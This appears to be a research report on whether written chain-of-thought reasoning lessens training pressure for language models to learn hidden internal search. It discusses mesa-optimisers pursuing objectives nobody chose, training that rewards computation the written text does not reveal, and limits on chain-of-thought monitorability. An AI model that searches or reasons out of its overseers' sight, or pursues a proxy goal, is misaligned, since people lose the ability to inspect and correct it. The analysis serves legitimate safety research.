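# Does reasoning in written steps reduce the pressure on AI models to learn internal search?

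## What does it mean for a model to search internally or in its text?

Large language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, AI companies have trained many of them as reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. In these steps, the model tries an approach, checks it, and goes back if it fails. AI safety researchers had worried for years that neural networks might do this kind of search internally, where nobody can read it, and perhaps in pursuit of a goal nobody chose. They now disagree about whether writing out the steps makes models less likely to learn internal search.

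### One route, found three ways

Suppose the task is to get from A to F in a graph with the one-way links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F. B leads only to D, which has no outgoing links, so the only route is A→C→E→F. The only choice is at A, between B and C.

A model could get this right from a memorised rule such as "at A, heading for F, go to C". A looser rule, "step to the neighbour whose letter is closest to the goal's", also happens to work. Both are heuristics, meaning learned rules that map a situation to a response without comparing candidates at run time. They need almost no computation, but the alphabetical one stops working if someone shuffles the labels.

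A model could also compare B and C inside a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output and yields one token. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the input passes through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates the activations, the numbers that hold the network's intermediate results. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers that learned to solve such puzzles this way. For every node, the activations hold a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer expands that set by merging in the sets of the nodes it contains. On the six-node graph, the sets start with the direct links: {B, C} for A, {D} for B, {E} for C, and {F} for E. After one merge, the set for C is {E, F}, while the set for B is still {D}. F is in C's set but not in B's, so the model outputs C. Because whole sets merge, the distance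 covered can double with each layer.

Or the model could write the search down. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study a depth-first search that moves to an unvisited child node or, if there is none, steps back to the parent. Starting from A, the text would run B, D, B, A, C, E, F. The steps back to B and A cross off the dead end, and the text records where the search has been. The working that a model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought. It began as a prompting trick in 2022 (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026), and reasoning models learn to produce it unprompted.

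The last two methods are easy to combine. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can run depth-first search while looking ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps at each move. F is three steps from A, so four layers would be enough to pick C straight away, which would shorten the written trace from seven tokens to three.

### Learned optimisers and their objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the standard version of the worry about internal search in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. This definition concerns a system's internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot establish that a system meets it. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water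 in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that works, but the cap itself runs no search.

Training is an optimiser in this sense, since gradient descent searches through possible weights for ones that do well on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. If it produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimiser (from *mesa*, Greek for "below", used as the opposite of *meta*).

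A mesa-optimiser has an objective of its own, and ordinary training never sets that objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π for the behaviour they produce. The base optimiser picks weights by how well the behaviour scores on its own objective, O_base. The objective inside the network, O_mesa, affects the score only through behaviour, so any two internal objectives that produce the same behaviour on the training data get the same score. The paper's example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to search for doors or for red things, and either would earn the same reward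 in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red clutter, an agent that searches for red things will navigate skilfully to the clutter. Its search still works but has the wrong objective, whereas the alphabetical heuristic from the six-node graph fails because the method itself stops working.

Hubinger and colleagues also thought training might favour such mismatches, because a stand-in for the real objective often takes less computation. Evolution selects for passing on genes, but a child who cared only about that would have to work out why a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than disliking pain. This applies only if training produces a mesa-optimiser, and they offered a formal model of when it would, which depends largely on how varied the tasks are.

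### How reinforcement learning trains a chain of thought

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one recipe for a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. For each question the model generated 16 outputs, each a chain of thought followed by an answer. A rule-based grader gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for placing the reasoning between the required markers. The algorithm then compared each output's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

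$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 outputs follow the format, four are right, and a right answer earns one point more than a wrong one. Each right output then gets an advantage *A* of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right outputs more probable and those of the wrong outputs less probable, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so a false start that the model abandoned gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

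This was enough to raise the score of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Over training, its outputs grew much longer and included more checking and more exploration of alternatives, though no one had given it worked examples of either.

The reward depended on the final answer "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". So a model that rules out B in its activations and writes only the good route gets the same reward as one that also writes out the dead end. *o1 is a bad idea*, an essay on this style of training, argues more generally that training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, whether or not that pattern is the reasoning the text appears to contain. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a model that learns to approve every Canadian applicant. The model may state that rule in its chain of thought or apply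 it silently in a single forward pass, and the training update can reinforce either.

Some rewards do apply to the text. DeepSeek capped the length of R1-Zero's outputs at 32,768 tokens and later at 65,536. For the full R1 model, it added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. Even these measures apply only to what the model writes and don't constrain its activations.

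### Two views of where the search goes

According to the *substitution view*, written search replaces internal search. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long series of dependent steps will not fit into one forward pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise reward by making the written reasoning more thorough, and once written search produces correct answers, internal search would add little further reward.

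The *token-cost view* starts from the fact that each extra token of reasoning reduces reward, whether through an explicit penalty, a length limit or accumulated errors. This lost reward is the token cost. A model that rules out B before writing anything finishes sooner and has fewer chances to make a mistake. The model also runs a full forward pass for every token, and *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) points out that when the next token is easy to predict, training favours using the leftover computation for hidden work that will be useful later. Written or external search can also provide a training target for the model's internal computation. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system whose network learned to match the move probabilities produced by its own computationally intensive tree search, which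 made the search stronger in the next round.

In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, the forum writers habryka and dxu had much the same disagreement about GPT-4. habryka could imagine a general search happening over a whole completion but had trouble imagining one inside a forward pass. dxu replied that the network in AlphaZero, a game-playing system of the same family, outputs only a distribution over the next move, but presumably computes something about what comes after because it learned by imitating a real search. They reached no big conclusion.

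The working-memory argument is too weak to establish the substitution view. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* itself says that only some of the relevant reasoning has to appear in the text. A model could therefore need its chain of thought to solve a hard problem and still search internally at every step.

### Ability, use and selection pressure

People on both sides tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether a model can search internally, whether it does, and whether training rewards it for doing so.

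A model can have the capacity to search without learning to do it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a small transformer learned to search almost perfectly when the researchers built the training graphs so that shortcuts would not help. When the same architecture was trained on simple random graphs, it did badly if the goal was several steps away, even at distances that had appeared in its training data. Language models also vary in which procedure they use. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a poem task on which earlier work had shown Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a later word in advance and writing towards it. Gemma completed the task by improvising. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

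Selection pressure is how strongly training pushes the weights towards a given internal procedure because that procedure raises reward. It can't be inferred just from whether a model is able to search internally or does so. A reasoning model might keep some internal search that it acquired while learning to predict text, long after reinforcement learning stopped rewarding it. The pressure could also exist without producing internal search. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent moves by small improvements, and that much of a search algorithm may need to be in place before it improves anything. The substitution and token-cost views are claims about pressure, but most experiments measure ability or use, so they provide only indirect evidence on the dispute.

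### What counts as search

The word "search" is confusing even when applied to written reasoning. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, objects that o1 runs no separate search program and simply produces one long chain of thought. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses "internalizing search" for models that write out a search in their own text, with its nodes, queue and costs visible. That is nearly the opposite of what "internal" means in this report.

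There is no agreed test for whether a network searches internally. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, observe that clear cases of search involve generating candidates, evaluating them and using the results to narrow the field, but that people often search in other ways. Someone planning a long trip, for example, decides early on that it will involve a flight, which rules out most of the possible plans without listing any of them. A tool built to find candidates would miss a network that worked through constraints like this. It is just as easy to detect a feature that isn't there. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a feature off the activations, might seem to detect "king safety" in a chess network when it is picking up the number of pieces on the board.

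*Clarifying mesa-optimization* questions whether there is a sharp line between search and heuristics. It gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who calculates almost nothing but relies on instincts shaped by years of careful calculation. The post expects networks to contain a messy collection of heuristics with search-like parts, and it predicts that maze-solving networks will not repeatedly apply one clean procedure. The set-merging transformers look like a counterexample, but they are tiny and their training data was designed to rule out heuristics, so the prediction may still hold for large language models.

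Several groups have tested for planning instead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal representation that causes a particular later word and also shapes the text leading up to it, as when a representation of "accountant" makes a model write "an" rather than "a". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about later text that a probe can only detect from information that changes the output when researchers alter it. Both are good tests of foresight, but a model can pass them while representing only one candidate for the later word. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, come closer to testing for search by checking whether models also represent alternatives. They found that models keep some information about correct continuations they did not use, but this does not show that the models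 score those alternatives.

Here, search means generating several candidate actions, plans or answers, scoring them and choosing by score. Internal search happens in the activations and never appears in the text, while written search produces the candidates, checks and backtracking as tokens. If changing a candidate or its score inside the network changes the choice, that is strong evidence of internal search. Merely being able to read the candidate with a probe is weak evidence. A mesa-optimiser must also represent the objective it uses for scoring, and whether a search in text can qualify is a separate question. The set-merging network barely meets this definition of search, because it never lists a route, but B and C are its candidates and reaching F is the score. Choosing a rhyme in advance counts as search only if the model weighed it against another.

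## Why might written search make internal search less worth learning?

In Hubinger and colleagues' model of when training produces a learned optimiser, the work of ruling out the many policies that would perform badly can be split between training and run time. They call this work optimisation power and measure it in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies left. Gradient descent can do some of it during training by tuning the network's responses, and the network can do the rest at run time by comparing options for the case in front of it. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training can do all the work. That approach does not scale to chess, Go and shogi, and the best programs of the time combined a hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics.

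### The 2019 model

Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of instance, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits of optimisation power, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A network that can do *x* bits of search at run time costs *f*(*x*) bits of training to build. The remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into tuning responses, but every kind of instance needs its own tuning, so each gets only 1/*N* of the total. Search at run time has no such problem, because all *x* bits go to whichever instance the network is facing. Training should therefore favour

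$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } P - f(x) \geq 0.$$

The paper doesn't specify *f*. If *P* = 1000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², each extra unit of search uses more tuning than the last. The expression then peaks at *x* = *N*/2, where the tuning used by another unit of search would equal what that unit adds.

With ten kinds of instance, the best *x* is 5. Building that much search takes 25 units of training and leaves 97.5 units of tuning per instance. The total is 102.5, against 100 from tuning alone, so search adds little. With 40 kinds of instance, the best *x* is 20. Tuning falls to 15 units per instance and the total is 35, against 25 without search. Increasing *P* adds tuning but does not change the best *x*, unless building that much search would take more than the whole training budget. At *N* = 100, for example, the ideal *x* of 50 would take 2,500 units, so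 *x* stops at about 32.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. *N* depends on how finely one divides up an environment, and *f* is assumed to be the same in every environment because a search algorithm is general. *x* is also limited, since a network has only so much computation at run time. Still, the model clearly predicts that run-time search should be well worth learning for reasoning models, because their training problems are many and varied, which makes *N* high. It doesn't address whether that search happens inside the network or in written steps.

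### Hard-coded search and memory

Two short passages in the same paper are relevant to this question, although it appeared five years before o1. In one, Hubinger and colleagues discuss systems in which designers build in a search algorithm and the network supplies only the objective. One such algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a game by sampling sequences of moves. The more optimisation the built-in algorithm does, the less the network gains by learning to search for itself, so they suggest that hard-coding the search might make mesa-optimisers less likely.

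The other passage concerns statefulness, the ability to save information and recall it later. A stateless network has to finish its whole computation before it produces an output. A network that can store intermediate results has much more time, which makes a complex optimisation process easier to learn. Their example is a recurrent network, which passes activations from one time step to the next. Here they expect the opposite effect, that memory makes mesa-optimisers more likely.

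A chain of thought resembles both the built-in tree search and the recurrent network. Like the tree search, it gives the model somewhere outside the forward pass to try options. But only the loop that samples a token and feeds it back in is hard-coded, and the model has to learn how to propose candidates, judge them and back up. In that respect it is closer to the recurrent network, with text as the memory.

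The two passages conflict less than they appear to, because memory helps learned optimisation anywhere in the computation, even when it is spread over thousands of tokens, whereas built-in search reduces the need for further search. So a chain of thought could increase the total amount of search a model learns while reducing the share that happens in its activations. It could also increase both, because each forward pass can start from the results of earlier ones. The outcome depends on how much extra search still increases reward once the model can do some search in writing.

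### Adding written search to the model

The 2019 model has no term for search outside the network. This report adds one below, as an illustration, to identify which assumptions the displacement argument depends on.

If written search adds *e* units to every instance, the quantity to maximise becomes (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* + *e*. Since *e* does not depend on *x*, the best *x* does not change, and with *N* = 40 it is still 20. So as long as every unit of search is worth as much as the one before, no amount of written search makes internal search less worth learning.

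Rewards do level off, though, because a correct answer cannot become more correct. Set tuning aside, let *u* = *x* + *e* be the total search, and suppose that the chance of a right answer is *R* = 1 − exp(−*u*/10). The gain from a little more internal search is then

$$\frac{dR}{dx} = \frac{1}{10}\, e^{-(x+e)/10},$$

where the *e* at the base of the power is the usual mathematical constant and the *e* in the exponent is the written search. With no search of either kind, one more unit of internal search adds about 0.1 to the reward. At *e* = 30, written search alone already gets 95% of answers right, and one more unit of internal search adds only about 0.005. The gradient towards internal search has fallen twentyfold.

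A gradient of 0.005 still points towards more internal search, so with enough training the model would learn it. For written search to displace internal search, something must also push against internal search. Suppose each unit of internal search lowers reward by 0.01, perhaps because it takes up capacity that the network could use for something else. Without written search, reward is highest at about 23 units of internal search. With *e* = 30, the first unit adds 0.005 to reward and subtracts 0.01, so the best amount is zero.

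The displacement argument needs rewards that level off and a cost of internal search that stays fixed while the benefit shrinks. The training cost *f*(*x*) can't be that cost, because it is already part of the total, and applying an always-increasing function to a total doesn't move its peak. Rewards must level off because otherwise each unit of internal search would add the same reward at every level of *e*. Learning written search also uses up some of *P*, which could crowd out internal search early in training, but this effect should fade as *P* grows.

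How quickly rewards level off depends partly on the training algorithm. DeepSeek's group comparison gives no output an advantage if all 16 in the group get the same reward. When 95% of outputs are right, about 44% of groups contain only right outputs, and the model learns nothing from them. In a group with a single failure, however, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the signal, so rewards level off more gradually than the formula implies.

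Task difficulty matters more. If developers replace solved problems with harder ones, for which the chance of success is 1 − exp(−*u*/100), the same 30 units of written search solve only 26% of them and reduce the gradient towards internal search by about a quarter. Written search therefore displaces internal search less on problems at the edge of the model's ability than on those it can already solve by writing. This weakens the case that displacement will make the most capable models safer, since developers have good reason to keep training them on problems those models can't yet solve.

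### When written search makes internal search more valuable

Adding *x* and *e* assumes that written and internal search do the same job. Economists call these substitutes, meaning that the more someone has of one, the less they gain from more of the other. With complements, having more of one makes the other more useful, as a printer does for ink.

Suppose a problem takes eight steps, with three options at each. A written search that tries everything has to check 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of steps. If the model can look ahead internally and discard one bad option at each step, only 2⁸ = 256 sequences remain. The reduction grows with the length of the search. Pruning shrinks a two-step search from nine sequences to four, a factor of about two, but it shrinks the eight-step search by a factor of almost 26. A model that has learned to write longer searches therefore gains more from the same internal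 skill. With room to write out 256 sequences, a model could search five steps deep without pruning and eight steps deep with it.

The pruning has to be accurate. If the model discards the right option 5% of the time at each step, the right sequence survives all eight steps only about 66% of the time. The written search cannot recover a discarded option unless the model goes back and reconsiders it.

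A heuristic that recognises bad options without looking ahead could provide this guidance and save just as many leaves as internal search. The chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues mention combine search with a heuristic in this way. Internal look-ahead beats a heuristic when the model can tell that an option is bad only by working out where it leads. In the six-node graph, B and C are both one step from A, and only the nodes after them show that B is a dead end. The example therefore shows that good guidance is rewarded, but internal search would be rewarded only on problems where heuristics fail.

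Written search and internal pruning can be substitutes on one problem and complements on another. If the model has enough tokens to write out all 6,561 sequences and finds the answer that way, pruning adds no reward. If it would run out of tokens first, or if each token reduces the reward, pruning can determine whether it finds the answer at all.

### The case for search across tokens

Several researchers expect advanced AI to rely mainly on written search. Fabien Roger made an early version of this argument in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023). He proposed that the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks would be built around language models, that these models could not find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass, and that they would solve complex tasks by writing English text. He gave this about a 20% chance, assuming such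 systems arrive before 2030.

Roger's case rests partly on how few sequential steps fit into one forward pass, and partly on which skills are easiest to learn. The second part bears directly on selection pressure. A model trained on human text can already read and write reasoning, so using text as working memory requires little new learning. A richer internal channel would need new circuits. Training would rarely reward building them, because their purpose would be to support reasoning over thousands of steps, which a half-built channel could not do. Roger also thought that sampling a single token at each step is useful in itself, since it discards noise and commits the model to one line of reasoning.

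In the terms of the 2019 model, Roger claims that search has a much lower *f* in text than in activations. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, because with enough compute, reinforcement learning might produce a private language more powerful than English or eliminate the scratchpad.

His expectation about text has held up well so far. According to *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), chain of thought let models improve by thinking for longer instead of by growing larger, and AI companies now train all the most capable models to work this way. *Whirlwind tour of chain of thought literature* gives a reason to expect this to last. Companies want architectures that they can train in parallel, because this makes training efficient, and such architectures will probably still need a chain of thought for long computations. These points suggest that capability will come from text, but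 they aren't evidence that models search less internally than they otherwise would. As the pruning example shows, most of the search could happen in text while internal look-ahead keeps it manageable.

Alex Mallen tried to compare the two kinds of search directly in *A quick experiment on LMs' inductive biases* (2024). Each candidate was a position and a short list of digits, and the model had to pick the candidate with the highest digit at its position, counting from zero. Given (2, [3, 2, 1]), (0, [2, 1, 3]) and (1, [2, 3, 1]), the values are 1, 2 and 3, so the third is right. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo could not do the task. GPT-4-turbo could do it to some extent, but only if the instructions came before the candidates rather than after, which let it work out each value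 as it read that candidate.

Mallen tentatively concluded that the most advanced search in transformers trained with current methods would come from written reasoning. The experiment took a day and used models that are now old. GPT-4-turbo also did nearly as badly at computing a single value when the instructions came last, so its failure may have had little to do with comparing candidates.

The post's argument about weights is more useful here than its results. At a single token position, a transformer cannot send several candidates through the same weights one after another. It would need ten copies of the scoring circuit to score ten candidates there in parallel. A written search can reuse one copy, with a different candidate in the text each time. If this is right, adding candidates increases the training needed for internal search in a way that it doesn't for written search. The argument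 is weaker when the candidates are already in the prompt, because the model can then score each one at its own position.

In *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans consider an even simpler skill, combining two facts without writing anything down. Earlier work had found that models struggle with this, for example when asked for the capital of the country where someone was born. If that difficulty were fundamental, they point out, many complex tasks for AI agents would need a chain of thought too. The inference is reasonable, but like the working-memory argument, it does not rule out planning between the written steps.

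The same gap came up in the comments on *Searching for Searching for Search*, a 2024 post by Rubi Hudson. One commenter observed that language models could already list ten options, rate them and pick the best if prompted. The commenter thought that if artificial general intelligence arrived in the next few years, this kind of search would enable it, rather than a hidden search deep in the network. Hudson agreed that external search would be much easier to identify, but replied that its power is hard to judge without understanding the model's internals. Two models might write equally orderly lists of ten options, but one might do far better because it had selected better options internally before writing any of them.

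### Was internal search worth learning in the first place?

The displacement argument assumes that internal search would be worth learning if models could not write. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) argued that it mostly would not be worth learning. By search he meant evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best one, which is close to the definition used here.

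He was criticising another argument from Hubinger and colleagues, based on compression. Training tends to favour simpler networks, and a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. For example, a list of every turn in a large, complicated maze is longer than a description of a general method for solving mazes. A training process that favours short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it had used only one maze.

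Vendrov replied that short programs are a human preference. Programmers' time costs more than computer time, so they write code that is brief and often wasteful. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. In deep learning, by contrast, the network has a fixed amount of computation, which Vendrov illustrated with at most 50 serial steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training optimises for the best approximate answer within those limits. Any search uses computation and memory that the network could have used for a better set of direct responses. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues had already expected a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimisers less likely.

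Vendrov allowed that training might still favour search in settings such as randomised mazes, where there are few regularities to exploit. The set-merging transformers, which had no shortcuts to learn, are one such case. He also limited his claim to search. Training might still produce other goal-directed behaviour, like that of a thermostat. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference without weighing alternatives.

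One commenter objected that Vendrov had described no algorithm that could match humans without searching. Vendrov gave the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level and, he thought, very likely does not consider many possibilities before it acts. Another commenter expected networks to end up in between, using many learned heuristics to make a limited search much more efficient. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, but expected gradient descent to produce something closer to the thermostat.

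johnswentworth (2022) gave the fullest reply in *What's General-Purpose Search*, arguing that critics had the wrong picture of search. On this account, people mostly plan by using constraints to narrow their options, as a traveller does by choosing a flight first, rather than by generating complete plans and discarding most of them. A system can create its own heuristics by dropping constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps the system decide which passages to try first. Search also breaks problems into subproblems that the same procedure can solve, so one general procedure is worth more than many specialised ones.

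This changed Vendrov's mind considerably. In the comments he wrote that general ways of producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect efficient learned search, despite its extra computation. He accepted the point about subproblems only for recurrent architectures, which can run the same procedure again on its own results, and noted that transformers are not recurrent. He still rejected the compression argument, because he thought training favours small weights rather than short descriptions. If most of GPT-3's parameters were dispensable, he argued, it should be possible to shrink the model by a factor of ten or a hundred, but in practice performance collapsed after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a factor of two is already a lot of freedom, and that he saw hints in some of his own mathematics that favouring small weights may be roughly equivalent to favouring short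 descriptions. Vendrov said such a result would be a crux for him.

Thane Ruthenis gave a reason for general search that does not depend on compression. Agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they cannot have memorised a response, and training on examples that never repeat creates a similar pressure. This is the effect of a large *N* in the 2019 model.

A chain of thought makes a transformer recurrent in the relevant sense, because the model can write down a subproblem, run the same weights on it and use the result. The argument about subproblems therefore applies to reasoning models, but it favours search across tokens. Vendrov's objection still applies within each forward pass, where the amount of computation is fixed. Together, the two arguments predict search in the text and mostly heuristics in the activations. The substitution view predicts the same thing for a different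 reason. If Vendrov was right, forward passes would have contained little search anyway, so written search has not displaced much.

His argument can also support the substitution view, because it gives internal search the drawback that the displacement argument needs, which is that it takes computation away from other uses. Once written search has left little extra reward for internal search, even a modest loss to those other uses could decide whether a model learns it. But the loss varies from token to token, and it is close to zero at the easily predicted tokens that the token-cost view relies on.

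## How much search fits into the computation behind one token?

Vendrov's objection is based on the fixed amount of computation in a forward pass, which any search has to share with everything else the network does. This limit is tighter for serial computation than for parallel computation, because a transformer can perform a vast number of operations at once but only a modest number one after another. Search needs both kinds, parallel computation to compare candidates and serial computation to follow each one several moves ahead.

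### Why information cannot flow back down

A model's computation can be laid out as a grid, with a column for each token of the text and a row for each layer. The activations at each point depend on the row below, both in the same column and, through a mechanism called attention, in the columns to its left. Each step of the computation therefore moves up one row. A prompt of 100,000 tokens provides that many columns, computed in parallel, but no chain of dependent steps through them can be longer than the number of layers.

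A model can send results from its top layers back to its bottom layers only by picking a token, adding it to the text and starting another forward pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases its working-memory argument on this limit, which forces any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps to pass through the text at some point. A model with 100 layers can run 100 layers of dependent computation for one token, and 100,000 layers if it writes 1,000 tokens.

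Text also carries little information back to the model's first layer. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token carries at most 18 bits. A full record of which nodes a search has visited in a 40-node graph takes 40 bits, or at least three tokens. Later token positions can also read the much richer activations at earlier positions, but only at a higher layer than the one that produced them, where fewer layers remain to use them.

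The argument includes no threshold for "sufficiently long." A model might need to write out the steps of a ten-step plan, or it might be able to work out the whole plan in the computation behind one token.

### Counting the steps between two tokens

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring the computation behind one token by its circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. They argue that counting layers is too vague because it is unclear what counts as a layer in a new architecture. Circuit depth treats a computation as a set of gates, each of which performs an elementary operation, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them or applying a simple function to one number. Gates that don't depend on each other run at the same time, so the depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input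 to output. Adding four numbers has depth 2, since two pairs can be added at once and then their sums. Adding *n* numbers has depth log₂ *n*, rounded up.

Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the definition takes the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ for } f} \;\; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P)$$

The circuits must also be of reasonable size, because a giant lookup table storing the answer to every possible input would make almost any computation look shallow. Opaque serial depth applies this measure to the stretches of computation between interpretable points. If the tokens count as interpretable, the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass, however many tokens the model writes.

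Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which gives a depth of 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time, adds up the four products and applies the activation function, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
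- The output multiplies four inputs by weights and adds them up, which gives 1 + 2 = 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 4,096 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would have depth 12 instead of 2, and the total would be 29. Making the hidden layers about a thousand times as wide therefore only about triples the total depth.

For the Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. These bounds depend little on the length of the text. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8.

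Depth has also grown slowly. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) puts frontier models at around 100 layers, about the same as GPT-3 six years earlier, while companies scaled up reasoning at run time by a factor of 10,000. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different rules and finds no open model with a written chain of thought that has an opaque serial depth above 17,000. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Companies have mostly added serial computation by generating more tokens, although looped transformers and latent reasoning could change that.

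### Thousands of operations, but how many search steps?

Gemma's depth of 4,490 is a count of operations, not of moves it can look ahead. Most of the model's 26 layers contribute 169 operations each: 71 in the attention mechanism, 68 in four normalisation steps, 28 in the feed-forward part and 2 in adding results together. About 40% of the depth of these layers therefore goes on normalisation, which keeps the activations in a suitable range.

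The total also depends on what counts as one operation. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the paper by Sheffield and colleagues, gets a bound of 1,954 for the same 1-billion-parameter model. It lets one gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a gate can handle several small numbers or do several operations in a row. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, a routine that repeatedly normalises 16 numbers adds 12,200 to the depth. The routine has no learned parameters and can't plan anything, and Redwood Research treats the result as a flaw in its definition.

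These figures are also only upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so researchers calculate the depth of a known circuit instead. A trained model may not use all its depth. Vegesna and Dahal note that many transformer layers typically contribute very little to the output.

Even if every layer contributed to the search, the number of search steps would depend on the algorithm. A 26-layer network that used its first layer to read the problem and each later layer to advance one step could look 25 steps ahead. Ma and Sojoudi proved a formula for depth-first search by which 26 layers would be enough to look more than eight million steps ahead. But their construction needs activations whose width grows with the number of nodes in the graph. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has only 1,152 numbers per token at each layer, so on large graphs its width would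 limit the search long before its depth did.

Some kinds of planning seem to have no such shortcut. A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning under uncertainty. In each state the planner chooses an action, which brings some reward and leads to a new state with some probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the problem's size cannot solve this planning problem in general. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass.

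This is the best theoretical reason to expect long planning to move into the text, but it describes how depth must grow as problems get larger, without giving a problem size at which a 100-layer network must fail. It also applies to exact solutions of the hardest cases, so a network could still plan well enough on typical ones.

### A search that doubles its reach

Finding a route through a graph is one problem where parallel work can replace many serial steps. The small transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* did this by merging sets of reachable nodes. On the six-node graph one merge was enough, so the doubling hardly showed. It is clearer on a chain of nine nodes, 1→2→3→…→9:

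| Merges so far | Nodes in node 1's set | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 8 |

The first merge adds node 2's set, {3}, to node 1's set. The second adds node 3's set, which has grown to {4, 5}, and the third adds node 5's set, which has grown to {6, 7, 8, 9}. Adding one node at a time would have taken seven merges instead of three. Node 1's set can double with each merge because all the nodes build their sets at the same time, whether or not those sets turn out to be useful.

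This also avoids the circuit-copy problem from the previous section, because each node has its own position in the prompt. The problem remains for candidates the model has to generate, since these have no position until the model writes them down.

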